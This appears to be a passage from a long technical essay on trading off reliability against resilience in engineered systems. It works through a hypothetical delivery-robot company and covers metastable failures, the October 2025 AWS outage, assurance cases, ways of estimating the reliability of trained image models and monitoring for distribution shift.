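Changes that make the delivery company's everyday service more dependable can leave the company less able to cope with a flood. Adding a recovery mechanism can also cause an outage when there is no flood. Neither result is inevitable, and the evidence is much stronger for some of these conflicts than for others.

### Tuning a system to the events people expect

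In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle use a simplified forest to show how good design can create fragility. A forester plants trees on a square grid and leaves some squares empty. One spark then lands on the grid. It does nothing on an empty square, but if it hits a tree, the fire burns the whole connected patch of trees. The yield is the share of the grid that still has trees afterwards, averaged over everywhere the spark might land.

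If the forester plants at random, the yield rises with the number of trees only up to a critical density. Beyond it, most trees belong to one huge patch that a single spark can destroy. A forester who knows where sparks usually land can do much better by leaving lines of empty squares as firebreaks. On a 32-by-32 grid, Carlson and Doyle reached yields above 0.9 by adding trees one at a time, each where it raised the expected yield most. Their designs have small patches where sparks are common and large ones where sparks are rare. These forests tolerate the expected sparks very well but are extremely sensitive to design flaws and to sparks in unexpected places.

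Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved a version of the model in which the best patch area is proportional to p^(−2/3), where p is the local chance of a spark. Suppose sparks are eight times as likely in the western half of a forest as in the eastern half. Eastern patches should then be four times as large, say 4 hectares compared with 1. The same total length of firebreak could instead divide the whole forest into equal patches of about 1.78 hectares. The average area that burns, in hectares, is then:

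| Where sparks land | Tuned patches | Equal patches |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly in the west, as expected | 1.33 | 1.78 |
| Equally in both halves | 2.50 | 1.78 |
| Mostly in the east | 3.67 | 1.78 |

The tuned forest loses a quarter less than the equal one if the forester predicts the pattern of sparks correctly, but about twice as much if the pattern reverses.

Some of the danger comes from the forester's goal of maximising the average yield, which treats one fire of 50 hectares the same as fifty fires of 1 hectare. Newman and colleagues gave large losses extra weight in a simulated forest of 128 by 128 squares. The average yield fell only from 0.904 to 0.900 with moderate risk aversion, or to 0.888 with strong risk aversion, and fires that destroy everything disappeared. They also expected the smaller patches to limit the damage from gaps in firebreaks and from changes in spark patterns, but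 did not test this. Carlson and Doyle mention that engineers commonly accept less than the peak yield.

Carlson and Doyle acknowledge that the model describes real forests poorly. In the two-dimensional version that Newman and colleagues solved, fires more than ten times a given size are about 32 times rarer than fires above that size, compared with only about three times rarer in records of real fires.

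Road networks offer a more realistic test. In *Resilience and efficiency in transportation networks*, Ganin, Kitsak and colleagues (2017) modelled traffic in 40 American urban areas and then slowed a random 5% of the roads to 1 km an hour. Los Angeles and San Francisco have similar delays on normal days, but the disruption raised delays by 9.5% in Los Angeles and by 56% in San Francisco. Traffic in Los Angeles spread to smaller roads, while in San Francisco it piled up on the main highways.

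Across the 40 areas, the correlation between normal delay and added delay was 0.49, so areas with less everyday delay also tended to have less added delay in a disruption, the opposite of a trade-off. Ganin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that efficiency and resilience are independent. The correlation is good evidence against a general rule that efficient networks are fragile. It doesn't show what would happen if one city closed its little-used roads to save money, and random closures are a milder test than an event that hits whatever the designers neglected.

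### Margins that shrink without a decision

Organisations can lose their safety margins without anyone deciding that they should. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes work as having three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organisation goes bankrupt, beyond the second, the workload is more than staff will accept, and beyond the third, the work is no longer safe. Managers push for lower costs, staff look for ways to save effort, and both pressures move the work towards the safety boundary. People learn which shortcuts work through small daily variations in how they do their jobs.

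Backup defences can hide this drift. Suppose the robot's software and a remote operator both have to confirm that a road is clear before the robot crosses. If busy operators start approving crossings without looking, there are no collisions, because the software still detects the cars. The software team may then relax its check to reduce false alarms, relying on the operators. Each group has saved time, and neither can see that the robot now has almost no protection.

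Rasmussen found this pattern in the loss of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. People in different parts of the business had made separate decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, added equipment, schedules and docking, and each made some sense from where it was made. He argues that removing the mistake that set off such an accident would probably only delay it until another ordinary variation had the same effect.

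Adding a margin may not help for long either, because people adapt to it. Rasmussen gives radar and anti-lock car brakes as examples. If the delivery company fits brakes that are 44% stronger and then raises the robots' speed by 20%, the robots need the same distance to stop as before, but one that fails to brake hits with 44% more energy. Rasmussen recommends making the boundary visible and letting people practise near it. The delivery company could display how much of the remote operator's hour is still free and stop adding robots when that free time falls below a set level.

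Rasmussen draws on court reports about Zeebrugge, Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl. All four cases ended in disaster, so they can't show how many organisations under the same pressure kept their safety margins. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift he describes in a computer simulation. This shows that his explanation is coherent, but not that drift is common.

The basic conflict is between safety and cost. Skipped maintenance, for example, harms both reliability and resilience. Reliability and resilience conflict with each other when managers treat a low failure rate as proof that they can cut the reserve, as the company did when it stopped training its operators to steer by hand.

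### Recovery that keeps a failure going

When a program sends a request to an online service and gets no reply within a few seconds, it usually tries again. Retrying makes the service more reliable if failures are brief and unrelated, just as independent spares make a robot more reliable.

Suppose that a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. A fault cuts its capacity to 600 for 30 seconds, so a queue of 6,000 requests builds up. Without retries, the service would clear the queue in another 30 seconds. But new requests now have to wait six seconds, and the programs that send them give up after five. If every request times out and its sender retries it twice, the load becomes

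800 × 3 = 2,400 requests a second.

The queue then grows by 1,400 requests a second, so later ones time out too. The fault is over, but the service is now using its capacity on replies that arrive too late.

Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) call this pattern a metastable failure in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*. To end it in this example, operators have to cut new requests below 333 a second, turning away almost 60% of customers. They could have prevented it by limiting retries to one for every five original requests, which would have kept the load from exceeding 960 requests a second.

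Caches can create the same vulnerability. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. A cache that answers 90% of requests from stored copies lets the service accept 3,000. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle. Brooker (2021) compares the organisational side of the problem to Rasmussen's work and adds that control engineers and health-care researchers already knew about such failures.

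Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of these failures. Metastable failures also caused at least 4 of the 15 major outages in a decade at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies. They are therefore an important cause of severe outages, but these figures don't measure how often retries do more harm than good. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, some of whom work at AWS, report in *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025) that retries, queues, health checks and similar mechanisms prevent or limit the vast majority of failures in the public cloud. They describe metastable failures as rare.

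A small design choice, such as the length of a queue, can decide whether a service recovers from overload. Isaacs and colleagues simulated a server that handles 10 requests a second and normally receives 5, with a five-second timeout and up to five retries. They raised the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then returned it to normal. The server recovered when its queue had room for 35 requests, but with room for 150 it was still overloaded half an hour later. The wait in a full queue is about 3.5 seconds with 35 requests and about 15 seconds with 150, which is well past the timeout. The longer queue turns away fewer requests during a brief surge, which looks like better reliability, but it fills up with requests whose senders have given up.

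Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, trace the problem to components that each stabilise themselves in ways that destabilise the others. The sender retries to get its answer and the server works through its queue, but together they sustain the overload. Making senders wait longer between retries can end the failure but adds delay. Farahbakhsh and colleagues find it better for the server to handle original requests before retries, which can eliminate the failure without that delay. So the conflict depends heavily on how designers combine the mechanisms.

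### The AWS outage of October 2025

On the night of October 19, 2025, a fault in recovery automation made DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services rely on, unreachable in northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives a detailed account. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. One AWS program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan of which addresses to list. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently from separate locations, so that the loss of one copy doesn't stop updates. That night, two copies interfered with each other:

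1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The second Enactor applied a much newer plan and started deleting old ones.
3. The first Enactor finally applied its plan, which was now out of date, over the newer one.
4. The second Enactor deleted that outdated plan, which removed every address for DynamoDB's main entry point in the region.

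The deletion also left every Enactor unable to apply another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. Redundancy made the race possible, because the race needed two Enactors. It was still avoidable, since checking the plan's age as part of each write would probably have caught the error.

DynamoDB was back within three hours, but other problems continued for almost twelve more hours. AWS's system for launching virtual servers has to keep a temporary registration, called a lease, with each physical machine. Many leases had expired during the outage, and the system tried to renew so many that renewals timed out and went back into the queue, which AWS describes as "congestive collapse". Engineers had no established procedure for this and tried several remedies before limiting new work and restarting selected machines, which cleared the queues.

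The next problem came from health checks, which remove faulty equipment from service. New servers were going into use before their network settings had arrived, so some checks failed on equipment that was working. The results switched between failure and success, which overloaded the checking system and triggered automatic failovers that took healthy capacity out of service. Connection errors stopped after engineers turned the failovers off. AWS's support site had a similar problem. It was designed to bypass an account system that stopped responding, but the system returned invalid answers instead, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

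Other redundancy worked, so customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use them. Virtual servers that were already running also stayed healthy. AWS switched off the DNS automation worldwide until it had fixed the race condition. It also planned to limit how much capacity a failover can remove, improve how it slows incoming work when queues grow, and regularly test the lease-recovery process. An automatic mechanism that can remove capacity needs a limit on how much it removes because it may act on wrong information.

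### What a change does to the evidence

AWS's engineers restored the service partly by changing a running system in ways that no procedure covered. Resilience often depends on such changes, but the evidence for a system's reliability describes the system before they were made. Engineers collect this evidence in a safety case or assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that retraining a model, refreshing its data or connecting a new tool can each change the risk and invalidate earlier evidence. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) requires a new assessment after every major change.

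Frequent changes can prevent evidence from accumulating. Suppose the delivery company needs 3,000 failure-free deliveries to support a claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000, but it updates the software every two weeks, after 500 deliveries. Even if none of those deliveries fails, the evidence for each version can only support a claim of at most about 6 failures in 1,000.

The company can keep some of the old evidence if it has good reason to think that an update did no harm. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes methods for finding the most pessimistic conclusion across all starting beliefs consistent with what an assessor is willing to state. Researchers have used these methods for new systems that seem to improve on the ones they replace. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*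 (2022) adds the case of a system moved to a new environment.

A simpler calculation shows how quickly confidence can fall. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the old version meets its target and 90% sure that the update made nothing worse. Without knowing how the two judgements are related, the assessor can be at least

0.95 + 0.90 − 1 = 85%

sure that the new version meets the target. After five such updates without fresh evidence, the guaranteed figure is only 45%.

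### When one measure serves both

When a design is modular, a change puts less of the existing evidence in doubt. Suppose the robot's positioning module always gives the route planner either a position accurate to 2 metres or a message that the position is unknown. If the company replaces the satellite receiver, it mainly has to retest whether the module still does this. The same interface lets the robot switch to its wheel counter in an emergency, because the planner receives the same kind of message from either source.

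*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends explicit promises like this between the parts of a machine that uses trained models. If an update keeps the promise, engineers may need to reassess only the part that changed. But if it changes what the messages mean, for example by giving positions relative to the kerb instead of the map, it may invalidate several claims at once.

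Engineers also need to know which claims depend on which parts. According to *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025), working this out by hand from an informal assurance case is laborious and error-prone. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes marking the uncertain claims in advance and estimating how much work each would take to re-establish, so that after an update engineers can revisit particular claims instead of the whole case. Retesting one module is not always enough, because in a metastable failure every component may work as its designers promised. Engineers therefore also have to test the whole system under heavy load and during recovery.

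A tested rollback, which restores the previous version, can justify releasing a fix sooner. Suppose a software fault strands 10 robots a day and a full test of the fix takes 14 days, so waiting for the test means 140 strandings. Releasing the fix at once has a 10% chance of stranding all 300 robots every day. If the company then needs a week to repair the damage, the expected number of strandings is 10% of 2,100, or 210, so waiting is better. If it can roll back after the first day and then wait for the full test, the expected number is 10% of 440 (300 on the first day plus 140 during the test), or 44, so releasing at once is better.

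That calculation works because the company can rescue stranded robots, but a rollback can't undo a collision. If the untested fix might make robots misjudge traffic, the company has to choose between adapting quickly and keeping its evidence valid. It should test the fix first and keep the robots away from roads in the meantime, even if many parcels arrive late.

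## How are reliability and resilience measured when a component is a trained model?

Before the delivery company can test a fix to its vision model, it has to decide what counts as a failure and which images to test it on. The model has no specification comparable to a brake's required stopping distance. Trained models also often violate the usual assumptions that trials are independent and conditions stay the same.

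### Why the usual estimate breaks down

Without a full specification, testers compare the model's answers with human labels for a set of images, and then have to choose a measure. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, find many measures for algorithms but no universal one. For a whole machine, they consider a rate of events, such as failures per mile, suitable in most cases.

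The same error rate per image can lead to very different chances of missing a person entirely. Suppose the vision model misses a person in 1% of images, and the robot takes 30 images as it approaches. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the person in all 30 would be 0.01³⁰, or 1 in 10⁶⁰. But if the model always missed the 1 person in 100 who wears a long raincoat and always recognised everyone else, the error rate per image would still be 1%, and the robot would miss 1 person in 100 in all 30 images.

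Clustered errors also make tests less informative. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 images without an error would support a claim of at most 1 error in 1,000. If the images come from only 30 streets, and the model gets either all or none of the images from a street right, the test contains 30 independent trials and supports a claim of at most about 1 in 10. A larger fleet doesn't solve the problem, because the robots all run the same model, so a hundred of them passing the same flooded street are closer to one trial than to a hundred.

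Hong and colleagues attribute many prediction errors to distribution shift, a change in conditions from those in the training data. They count the training data as part of the operating environment, so an object that never appeared in the training images is outside the conditions the model was meant for. This definition helps engineers explain a failure, but a manufacturer shouldn't use it to decide what counts as a failure, because it could then excuse almost any surprising error. A buyer needs an operating domain that can be checked independently, such as a list of streets and weather conditions.

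Retraining also does not necessarily bring the error rate towards zero. Some images are ambiguous even to people, and a correction can make the model worse on other images. Many reliability growth models assume a finite number of faults that falls with each correction, which describes retraining poorly.

### Weighting errors by use

A single error rate hides where the errors are. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, instead build up the probability that a classifier mislabels the next input it receives in use. Their method has four steps:

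1. Divide the possible inputs into cells, each so small that everything in it should have the same correct label. This is plausible for real images, because pictures of different things usually differ by some minimum amount.
2. Estimate how often inputs fall into each cell in use. Dong and colleagues do this by smoothing a sample of collected inputs into a continuous density.
3. Estimate the error rate in each cell by generating random inputs there and counting how many the classifier mislabels. The collected data supply the correct label. If a cell contains no data, it gets whichever label the classifier itself gives most often there, and if it contains conflicting labels, the method counts every answer there as wrong.
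4. Multiply each cell's share of use by its error rate, and add the results.

An example with four invented kinds of scene shows the arithmetic, although real cells would be far smaller:

| Scene | Share of images | Error rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry pavement | 0.80 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |
| Wet pavement | 0.15 | 0.002 | 0.0003 |
| Low sun | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.0008 |
| Standing water | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.0020 |
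| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0035 |

The model mislabels 3.5 images in 1,000, and more than half of these errors come from the 1% of images that show standing water. If the shares change to 60%, 30%, 4% and 6% in a wet autumn, the same model mislabels 13.7 images in 1,000.

The weighted sum can therefore carry a classifier's reliability estimate over to a new environment, which Littlewood and Strigini could not do for ordinary programs. This works only if the error rate within each cell stays the same and the tests covered every cell that matters in the new environment.

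Both the shares and the error rates are estimates, so Dong and colleagues carry their uncertainty into the total. Suppose the share for standing water has a standard error of 0.003 and its error rate has a standard error of 0.05. If the two estimates are independent, the variance of their product is

(0.20² × 0.003²) + (0.01² × 0.05²) + (0.003² × 0.05²) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁻⁷,

which gives a standard error of about 0.0008. Even if the company knew the other rows exactly, the 97.5% upper bound on the total would be

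0.0035 + 1.96 × 0.0008 ≈ 0.0051,

or about 5 errors in 1,000 images. The cheapest way to tighten the bound is to collect more pictures of standing water, since more pictures of dry pavement would hardly change it.

Dong and colleagues tried the method on a challenge from Siemens Mobility, in which a classifier sorts points on a square into two classes that could represent red and green traffic lights. They divided the square into 62,500 cells and estimated a misclassification probability of 0.49%. The unweighted average error rate across cells was 0.30%. The weighted figure is higher because many points lie near the boundary between the classes, where the errors cluster.

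However, the classifier got 1.8% of the separate test points wrong. Dong and colleagues attribute the low error rate within cells to the classifier's robustness. But the method assumes that its data represent real use. If the test points do too, the test error directly estimates the same probability, so an estimate almost four times lower is worrying. The test error is also far above the method's upper bound, which is only 0.001 percentage points higher than the estimate. On another set of points with sparse data, the method estimated 0.83% and the test error was 8.0%. With dense data, the figures were much closer, at 0.52% and 0.79%.

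Small test sets might explain part of the gap, but the pattern suggests that empty cells are the cause. If the classifier is consistently wrong throughout an empty cell, the method treats the wrong answer as the correct label and records no errors there. An assessor should therefore report how much of the total depends on cells without data.

### From points to photographs

When the inputs are photographs, there are too many cells to examine them all. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, and dividing the range of each into ten parts would give 10³⁰⁷² cells. Dong and colleagues therefore use a neural network to compress each image into a few numbers, and use those to estimate how common the image is. They then test a random sample of cells, each built around an image they already have. This makes the calculation possible, but it gives no weight to conditions missing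 from the images, such as floods if the company has no pictures of them.

The method also assumes that inputs are spread evenly within a cell, which affects the choice between two versions of a model. In adversarial training, developers add deliberately altered images to the training data so that small changes are less likely to mislead the model. On CIFAR-10, a public set of small photographs, this lowered the estimated probability of misclassification but raised the error on ordinary test images from 8.5% to 16.3%. The retrained model is the better choice only if images in use vary as the method assumes. Rain and glare change pixels in patterns, so a developer would need evidence that random changes are a fair substitute.

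Dong and colleagues tested a real wheeled robot that recognised five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training lowered its average precision, a standard score for object detection, from 0.98 to about 0.81. They concluded that this training can reduce reliability if it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs too much.

Such an estimate can fill the gap in the braking robot's fault tree, which left out the vision model. For a simulated underwater inspection vehicle, Dong and colleagues first used a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team asks what would happen if each flow of data were late, wrong or missing. They then drew a fault tree in which a misclassified object leads the vehicle too close to equipment such as a pipeline. Once somebody sets a tolerable risk for the whole vehicle, the tree can be used to calculate how reliable the classifier has to be. Dong and colleagues suggest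 basing the tolerable risk on the safety record of human divers and remote operators, but say that data on it may be lacking. The delivery company would also have to convert errors per image into errors per encounter before adding them to its tree, because 30 images of the same person do not give the robot 30 independent chances to stop.

### Attacking and retraining an image model

A misclassification probability describes a model at one moment. To measure resilience, researchers have to follow the model as its performance falls and recovers. Gula, Ellis and colleagues (2020), in *Software and System Reliability Engineering for Autonomous Systems Incorporating Machine Learning*, argued that such systems need formal methods from both disciplines because they are vulnerable to attacks as well as ordinary failures. Faddi, da Mata and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative assessment of machine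 learning reliability and resilience*, then applied both to one image classifier. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, describe how the experiment worked:

1. The researchers trained a neural network on 50,000 of CIFAR-10's 60,000 images until it reached a set accuracy, such as 70%. Each image belongs to one of ten classes.
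2. They altered images from the remaining 10,000 with two kinds of adversarial attack.
3. They tested the network on a mixture of clean and altered images, and recorded its misclassifications and accuracy.
4. They retrained it on the mixture and attacked it again, for about 30 rounds.

The first attack, the fast gradient sign method, calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's error, then changes every value by the same amount in the direction that increases it. The second, projected gradient descent, takes several smaller steps and recalculates the direction after each one. A noise level between 0 and 1 limits how much either attack can change the image. In *Application of reliability and resilience models to machine learning* (2023), an earlier thesis on the same approach, Faddi describes the contest as a game in which one side tries to maximise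 misclassifications and the other tries to minimise them.

For reliability, Faddi and colleagues fitted growth models to the running total of misclassifications. The models assume a fixed number of failures, ω, that unlimited testing would reveal. Each failure not yet found has a chance h of appearing in the next round. Conditions such as the noise level can change that chance to

1 − (1 − h)^g,

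where g is 1 under baseline conditions and larger when conditions make failures more likely. If ω is 1,000 and h is 0.1, the model expects 100 failures in the first round under baseline conditions. If stronger noise doubles g, it expects 190.

Faddi and colleagues tried six formulas for how h changes from round to round. They fitted the models to 90% of the record and used the rest to check their predictions. Models that included conditions such as noise followed the misclassifications more accurately than those without them. The two best models used the type III discrete Weibull and truncated logistic formulas.

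For resilience, they modelled accuracy on the mixed images as a curve in which each round's accuracy is the previous round's plus a change:

r(t) = r(t − 1) + Δr(t).

A regression predicts the change in accuracy from the strength of the attack and details of the retraining. For example, if the predicted change is 3 − 10ε percentage points, where ε is the noise level, accuracy would rise by 2 points in a round with ε at 0.1 and fall by 5 points in a round with ε at 0.8. A linear regression with interactions, which allow the effect of one factor to depend on another, fitted best. Noise might do more harm, for instance, when a larger share of the attacks use projected gradient descent. In the experiment, accuracy fell at first, then recovered and improved as the retraining continued.

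The experiment shows that engineers can collect suitable data for both kinds of model during ordinary training and testing. It is weaker evidence that the fitted models would predict failures in use. The researchers chose the noise levels themselves, so they had information about the attack that an operator would lack. The record has about 30 rounds, so its last 10% is only about three. The assumption of a fixed number of failures is also doubtful, since an attacker can keep making new images that the network gets wrong.

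The measured recovery may overstate how well the network learned to resist attacks in general. The altered images came from the same 10,000 originals throughout, so the network may partly have learned those pictures instead. Testing each round on originals the network had never seen would show how much of the recovery was general. It is also unclear what should count as a failure at high noise levels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, a change close to 1 can turn almost any pixel black or white, and a person might not recognise the image either.

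The horizontal axis of the accuracy curve counts rounds of retraining, not hours. After a real attack, somebody has to notice it, collect and label the altered images, retrain the model and test the new version before releasing it. A delivery company would need to measure how long all of those steps take to know its time to restore service. Because the researchers repeated two known attacks, the later rounds mostly test robustness. A better test of resilience would introduce a third kind of attack without warning the people responsible for the model.

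### Failures per mile in California

Records from real use avoid some of these problems, but companies keep most of them private. Zheng and colleagues set up DR-AIR, a free online repository, to make the available data easier to use. It contains the data from the image experiment, tests of classifiers trained on unbalanced data, simulated driving errors, and reports on self-driving cars in California.

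It also includes descriptions of AI incidents, mostly from news reports. Of the 126 incidents recorded up to October 2021, 72 concerned reliability, and 29 of those involved deaths or injuries. Researchers can use these reports to help identify causes, but not to estimate a failure rate, because the reports don't show how much the systems were used and some incidents may have gone unreported.

The California reports do include exposure, in the form of each car's monthly mileage. Companies testing self-driving cars on public roads also had to report disengagements, in which the software or the human driver ended autonomous mode for safety reasons. Pan and colleagues reanalysed 479 disengagements from four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. The cars and their software have changed a lot since then, so the results are more useful for teaching the method than for judging the companies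 today.

For each company, the model's expected number of disengagements in month t is

miles driven × e^(α + βt).

The figure e^β is the factor by which disengagements per mile change each month, so a value below 1 means reliability growth.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly factor e^β | Dispersion φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | 0.979 | 2.03 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | 0.930 | 1.09 |
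| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | 0.864 | 2.99 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | 1.008 | 1.12 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the fewest per mile, because its cars drove about 2.7 million miles, compared with about 98,000 for Zoox.

The dispersion φ measures how unevenly the events fell across months. In a Poisson process, the variance of a count equals its mean, so φ is about 1. Waymo's counts varied about twice as much, perhaps because one software problem or one difficult route caused several disengagements in the same month. Uneven counts contain less information about a trend, so Pan and colleagues multiply the standard error of β by √φ.

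This changes the conclusion about Waymo. Its β is −0.021, and the standard error is 0.011 before the correction and 0.016 after it. The corrected 95% interval is

−0.021 ± 1.96 × 0.016,

or about −0.052 to 0.010. Waymo's rate could have been falling by 5% a month or rising by 1%. Pan and colleagues therefore recommend that the company keep monitoring instead of reporting progress. For Cruise and Pony AI, the intervals stay below zero after the correction. Cruise's disengagements per mile fell by about 7% a month, or more than 80% over the two years. Zoox's rate shows no clear trend, but its cars had driven too little for the data to reveal a modest one.

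An earlier analysis of the same records by Jie Min and colleagues modelled each vehicle separately and, according to Zheng and colleagues, suggested that both Waymo and Cruise were improving. For Waymo, Pan and colleagues' best estimate is also a fall, of about 2% a month, so the two analyses differ over how much confidence the data justify. Pan and colleagues combined each company's vehicles into monthly totals, which hides differences between vehicles. Their correction for uneven counts widens the interval but doesn't explain the unevenness.

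Even a clear fall in disengagements may not mean that a car has become safer. The disengagement rate rises when a cautious driver takes over early and falls when a driver overlooks a hazard. A company can also lower its rate by moving the cars to easier roads. Pan and colleagues advise against adding collisions to disengagements without accounting for each event's severity. The cleaned disengagement files don't record which software version each car was running, so an analyst can't tell whether an update helped. The delivery company should record the version, route and weather for every trip, including trips without a failure.

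### When one module's error causes another

In a self-driving car's perception system, an error in one module can cause errors in the next. Fenglian Pan and colleagues modelled this process in *Reliability modeling for perception systems in autonomous vehicles* (2024). In their system, one module detects objects in two dimensions, another detects them in three, and a third combines the results to locate each object. If both detectors miss a cyclist, the third module cannot locate the cyclist.

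Zheng and colleagues collected the simulator data behind the model by running seven 20-second driving scenarios in weather that included clear skies and constant or intermittent rain, snow and fog. They made the detectors miss objects, either throughout a run or only in its second half, and recorded the errors that followed in all three modules.

The model gives each module a baseline error rate of its own, then adds to it after errors in the modules it depends on. Suppose the locating module would make 1 error every 100 seconds by itself. The two-dimensional detector makes 2 errors in that time, and each causes an average of 0.5 further errors in the locating module. If the other detector is working perfectly, the locating module makes

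1 + (0.5 × 2) = 2 errors every 100 seconds.

Halving the detector's errors would reduce this to 1.5, even with the locating module unchanged. An engineer who modelled the modules separately would miss this benefit. The model that included triggering was more accurate at predicting errors in the simulated data than models that treated each module separately, whether those used a constant or a changing error rate.

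When researchers inject errors, they have the advantage of knowing which error they caused. On a real road, fog may make all three modules worse at once, and the record could look much like one in which the detectors' errors had spread to the locating module. Improving one detector would help the locating module if errors spread, but not if fog is affecting it directly. But simulated errors may spread differently from natural ones, so researchers still need to check the effect sizes on real cars.

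Dependence between errors matters just as much when several sensors do the same job. Berk and colleagues (2017) considered a simplified majority-vote system in which perception fails only if more than half of the sensors are wrong. They concluded that test drives can feasibly establish the system's reliability if the sensors' errors are only weakly dependent.

Suppose a system of three sensors must fail in no more than 3 of every 100 million situations. By the 3/n rule, showing this by testing the whole system would take 100 million situations without a failure. If the sensors' errors are independent, each sensor can be wrong as often as once in 10,000 situations, and testers can show that a sensor meets this limit with about 30,000 error-free situations. But as with Butler and Finelli's three program versions, such short tests would probably miss rare shared errors that make the system fail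 too often. Sensors with models trained on the same images may well share many of their errors.

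## How does a system with trained models detect trouble, fall back and adapt?

When the delivery robot turns into the flooded street, its vision model labels the water as pavement. The software has to detect that it can't trust the label, a simpler mechanism has to keep the robot out of danger, a person has to take over, and the company has to change the system before the next flood. Testing before release can't replace these steps. *Towards a Resilience Assurance Model for Robotic Autonomous Systems* (Campean, Kabir and colleagues, 2021) points out that the safety argument for a conventional machine depends on assumptions about failure rates, surroundings and operators, and that these assumptions can stop being true for a system that keeps changing.

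*Grand Challenges in Resilience* (Bagchi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019) calls recovery during operation "resilience by reaction", but says engineers can design it in beforehand. They do so with certain events in mind, and some of the resulting mechanisms, but not all, also work for events they weren't designed for.

### Detecting that something is wrong

The most dependable flood detector is probably a float switch under the robot, which closes when water reaches it. It doesn't use the vision model, so it works even when the model is wrong. But engineers will only fit one if they have thought of floods. To catch events they didn't anticipate, they look for signs that the model is getting input it can't handle reliably.

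One sign of trouble is low confidence. A classifier usually gives each possible label a probability, and the highest of these is its confidence. In *Modeling Resilience of Collaborative AI Systems*, Rimawi and Todescato (2024) studied a robot arm that sorts objects of three colours and asks a person to do the task when its confidence is below a threshold. They set the threshold at 0.40. At 0.33 the robot would hardly ever ask for help, because the highest of three probabilities can't be less than a third, and at 0.50 it had to train for longer before it could work alone.

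The probabilities have to add up to 1 even when no label fits, so if the robot's model knows only pavement, road, wall and person, it may give floodwater a 97% probability of being pavement. Developers can calibrate these probabilities so that about 90% of labels with a confidence of 0.9 are correct, but this holds only for inputs like those used for calibration. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Safety Gating for Vision–Language–Action Manipulation Under Domain Shift*, a 2026 paper on robots that follow spoken or written instructions, gives the same warning about its own safety gate.

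Another approach is to test whether an image resembles the training data before using its label. Bagchi and colleagues describe systems that reject unfamiliar images. Some of these systems rely on the classifier's confidence and so share its weakness, and an attacker can alter an unfamiliar image until it passes. Bagchi and colleagues suggest checking each internal layer of the network, not just the input. Such tests can catch unforeseen events if the events look unusual by the test's measure. A test might miss smooth brown water, for example, because it may look much like smooth wet tarmac.

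A drift monitor examines many inputs over time. Suppose that in a normal week, 100 of 10,000 trips include a stretch of low confidence. If trips are independent, that count usually varies by about 10, so a week with 160 is strong evidence that something has changed. The monitor can detect a change without identifying it, but not in time to help the first robot that reaches the water. *Artificial intelligence in mental health care*, a 2026 review, recommends setting the triggers for retraining in advance. Setting them early also makes it harder for a team to explain the evidence away.

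### False alarms and missed floods

Each of these detectors needs a threshold, which is hard to choose when events are rare. Suppose the fleet covers 100,000 street blocks a month, and 20 of them contain something the vision model will dangerously misread. An operator spends two minutes on each alarm.

| Setting | Dangerous blocks caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Operator time |
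|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious: catches 95%, false alarm on 5% of safe blocks | 19 | 1 | 4,999 | 0.4% | 167 hours |
| Middle: catches 80%, false alarm on 1% | 16 | 4 | 1,000 | 1.6% | 34 hours |
| Relaxed: catches 60%, false alarm on 0.1% | 12 | 8 | 100 | 11% | 4 hours |

The cautious detector correctly classifies 95% of dangerous blocks and 95% of safe ones, but it gives about 263 false alarms for every real one because safe blocks are so much more common. Compared with the middle setting, it catches three more dangerous blocks but gives about 4,000 more false alarms. That is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous block does more harm than about 1,300 false alarms.

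False alarms also make people worse at responding to real ones. *Transforming clinical data into wisdom* describes how nurses tire of automatic alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when the alerts interrupt them about patients who are clearly not at risk. A remote operator who has dismissed 200 false alarms may also dismiss the real one about the flood.

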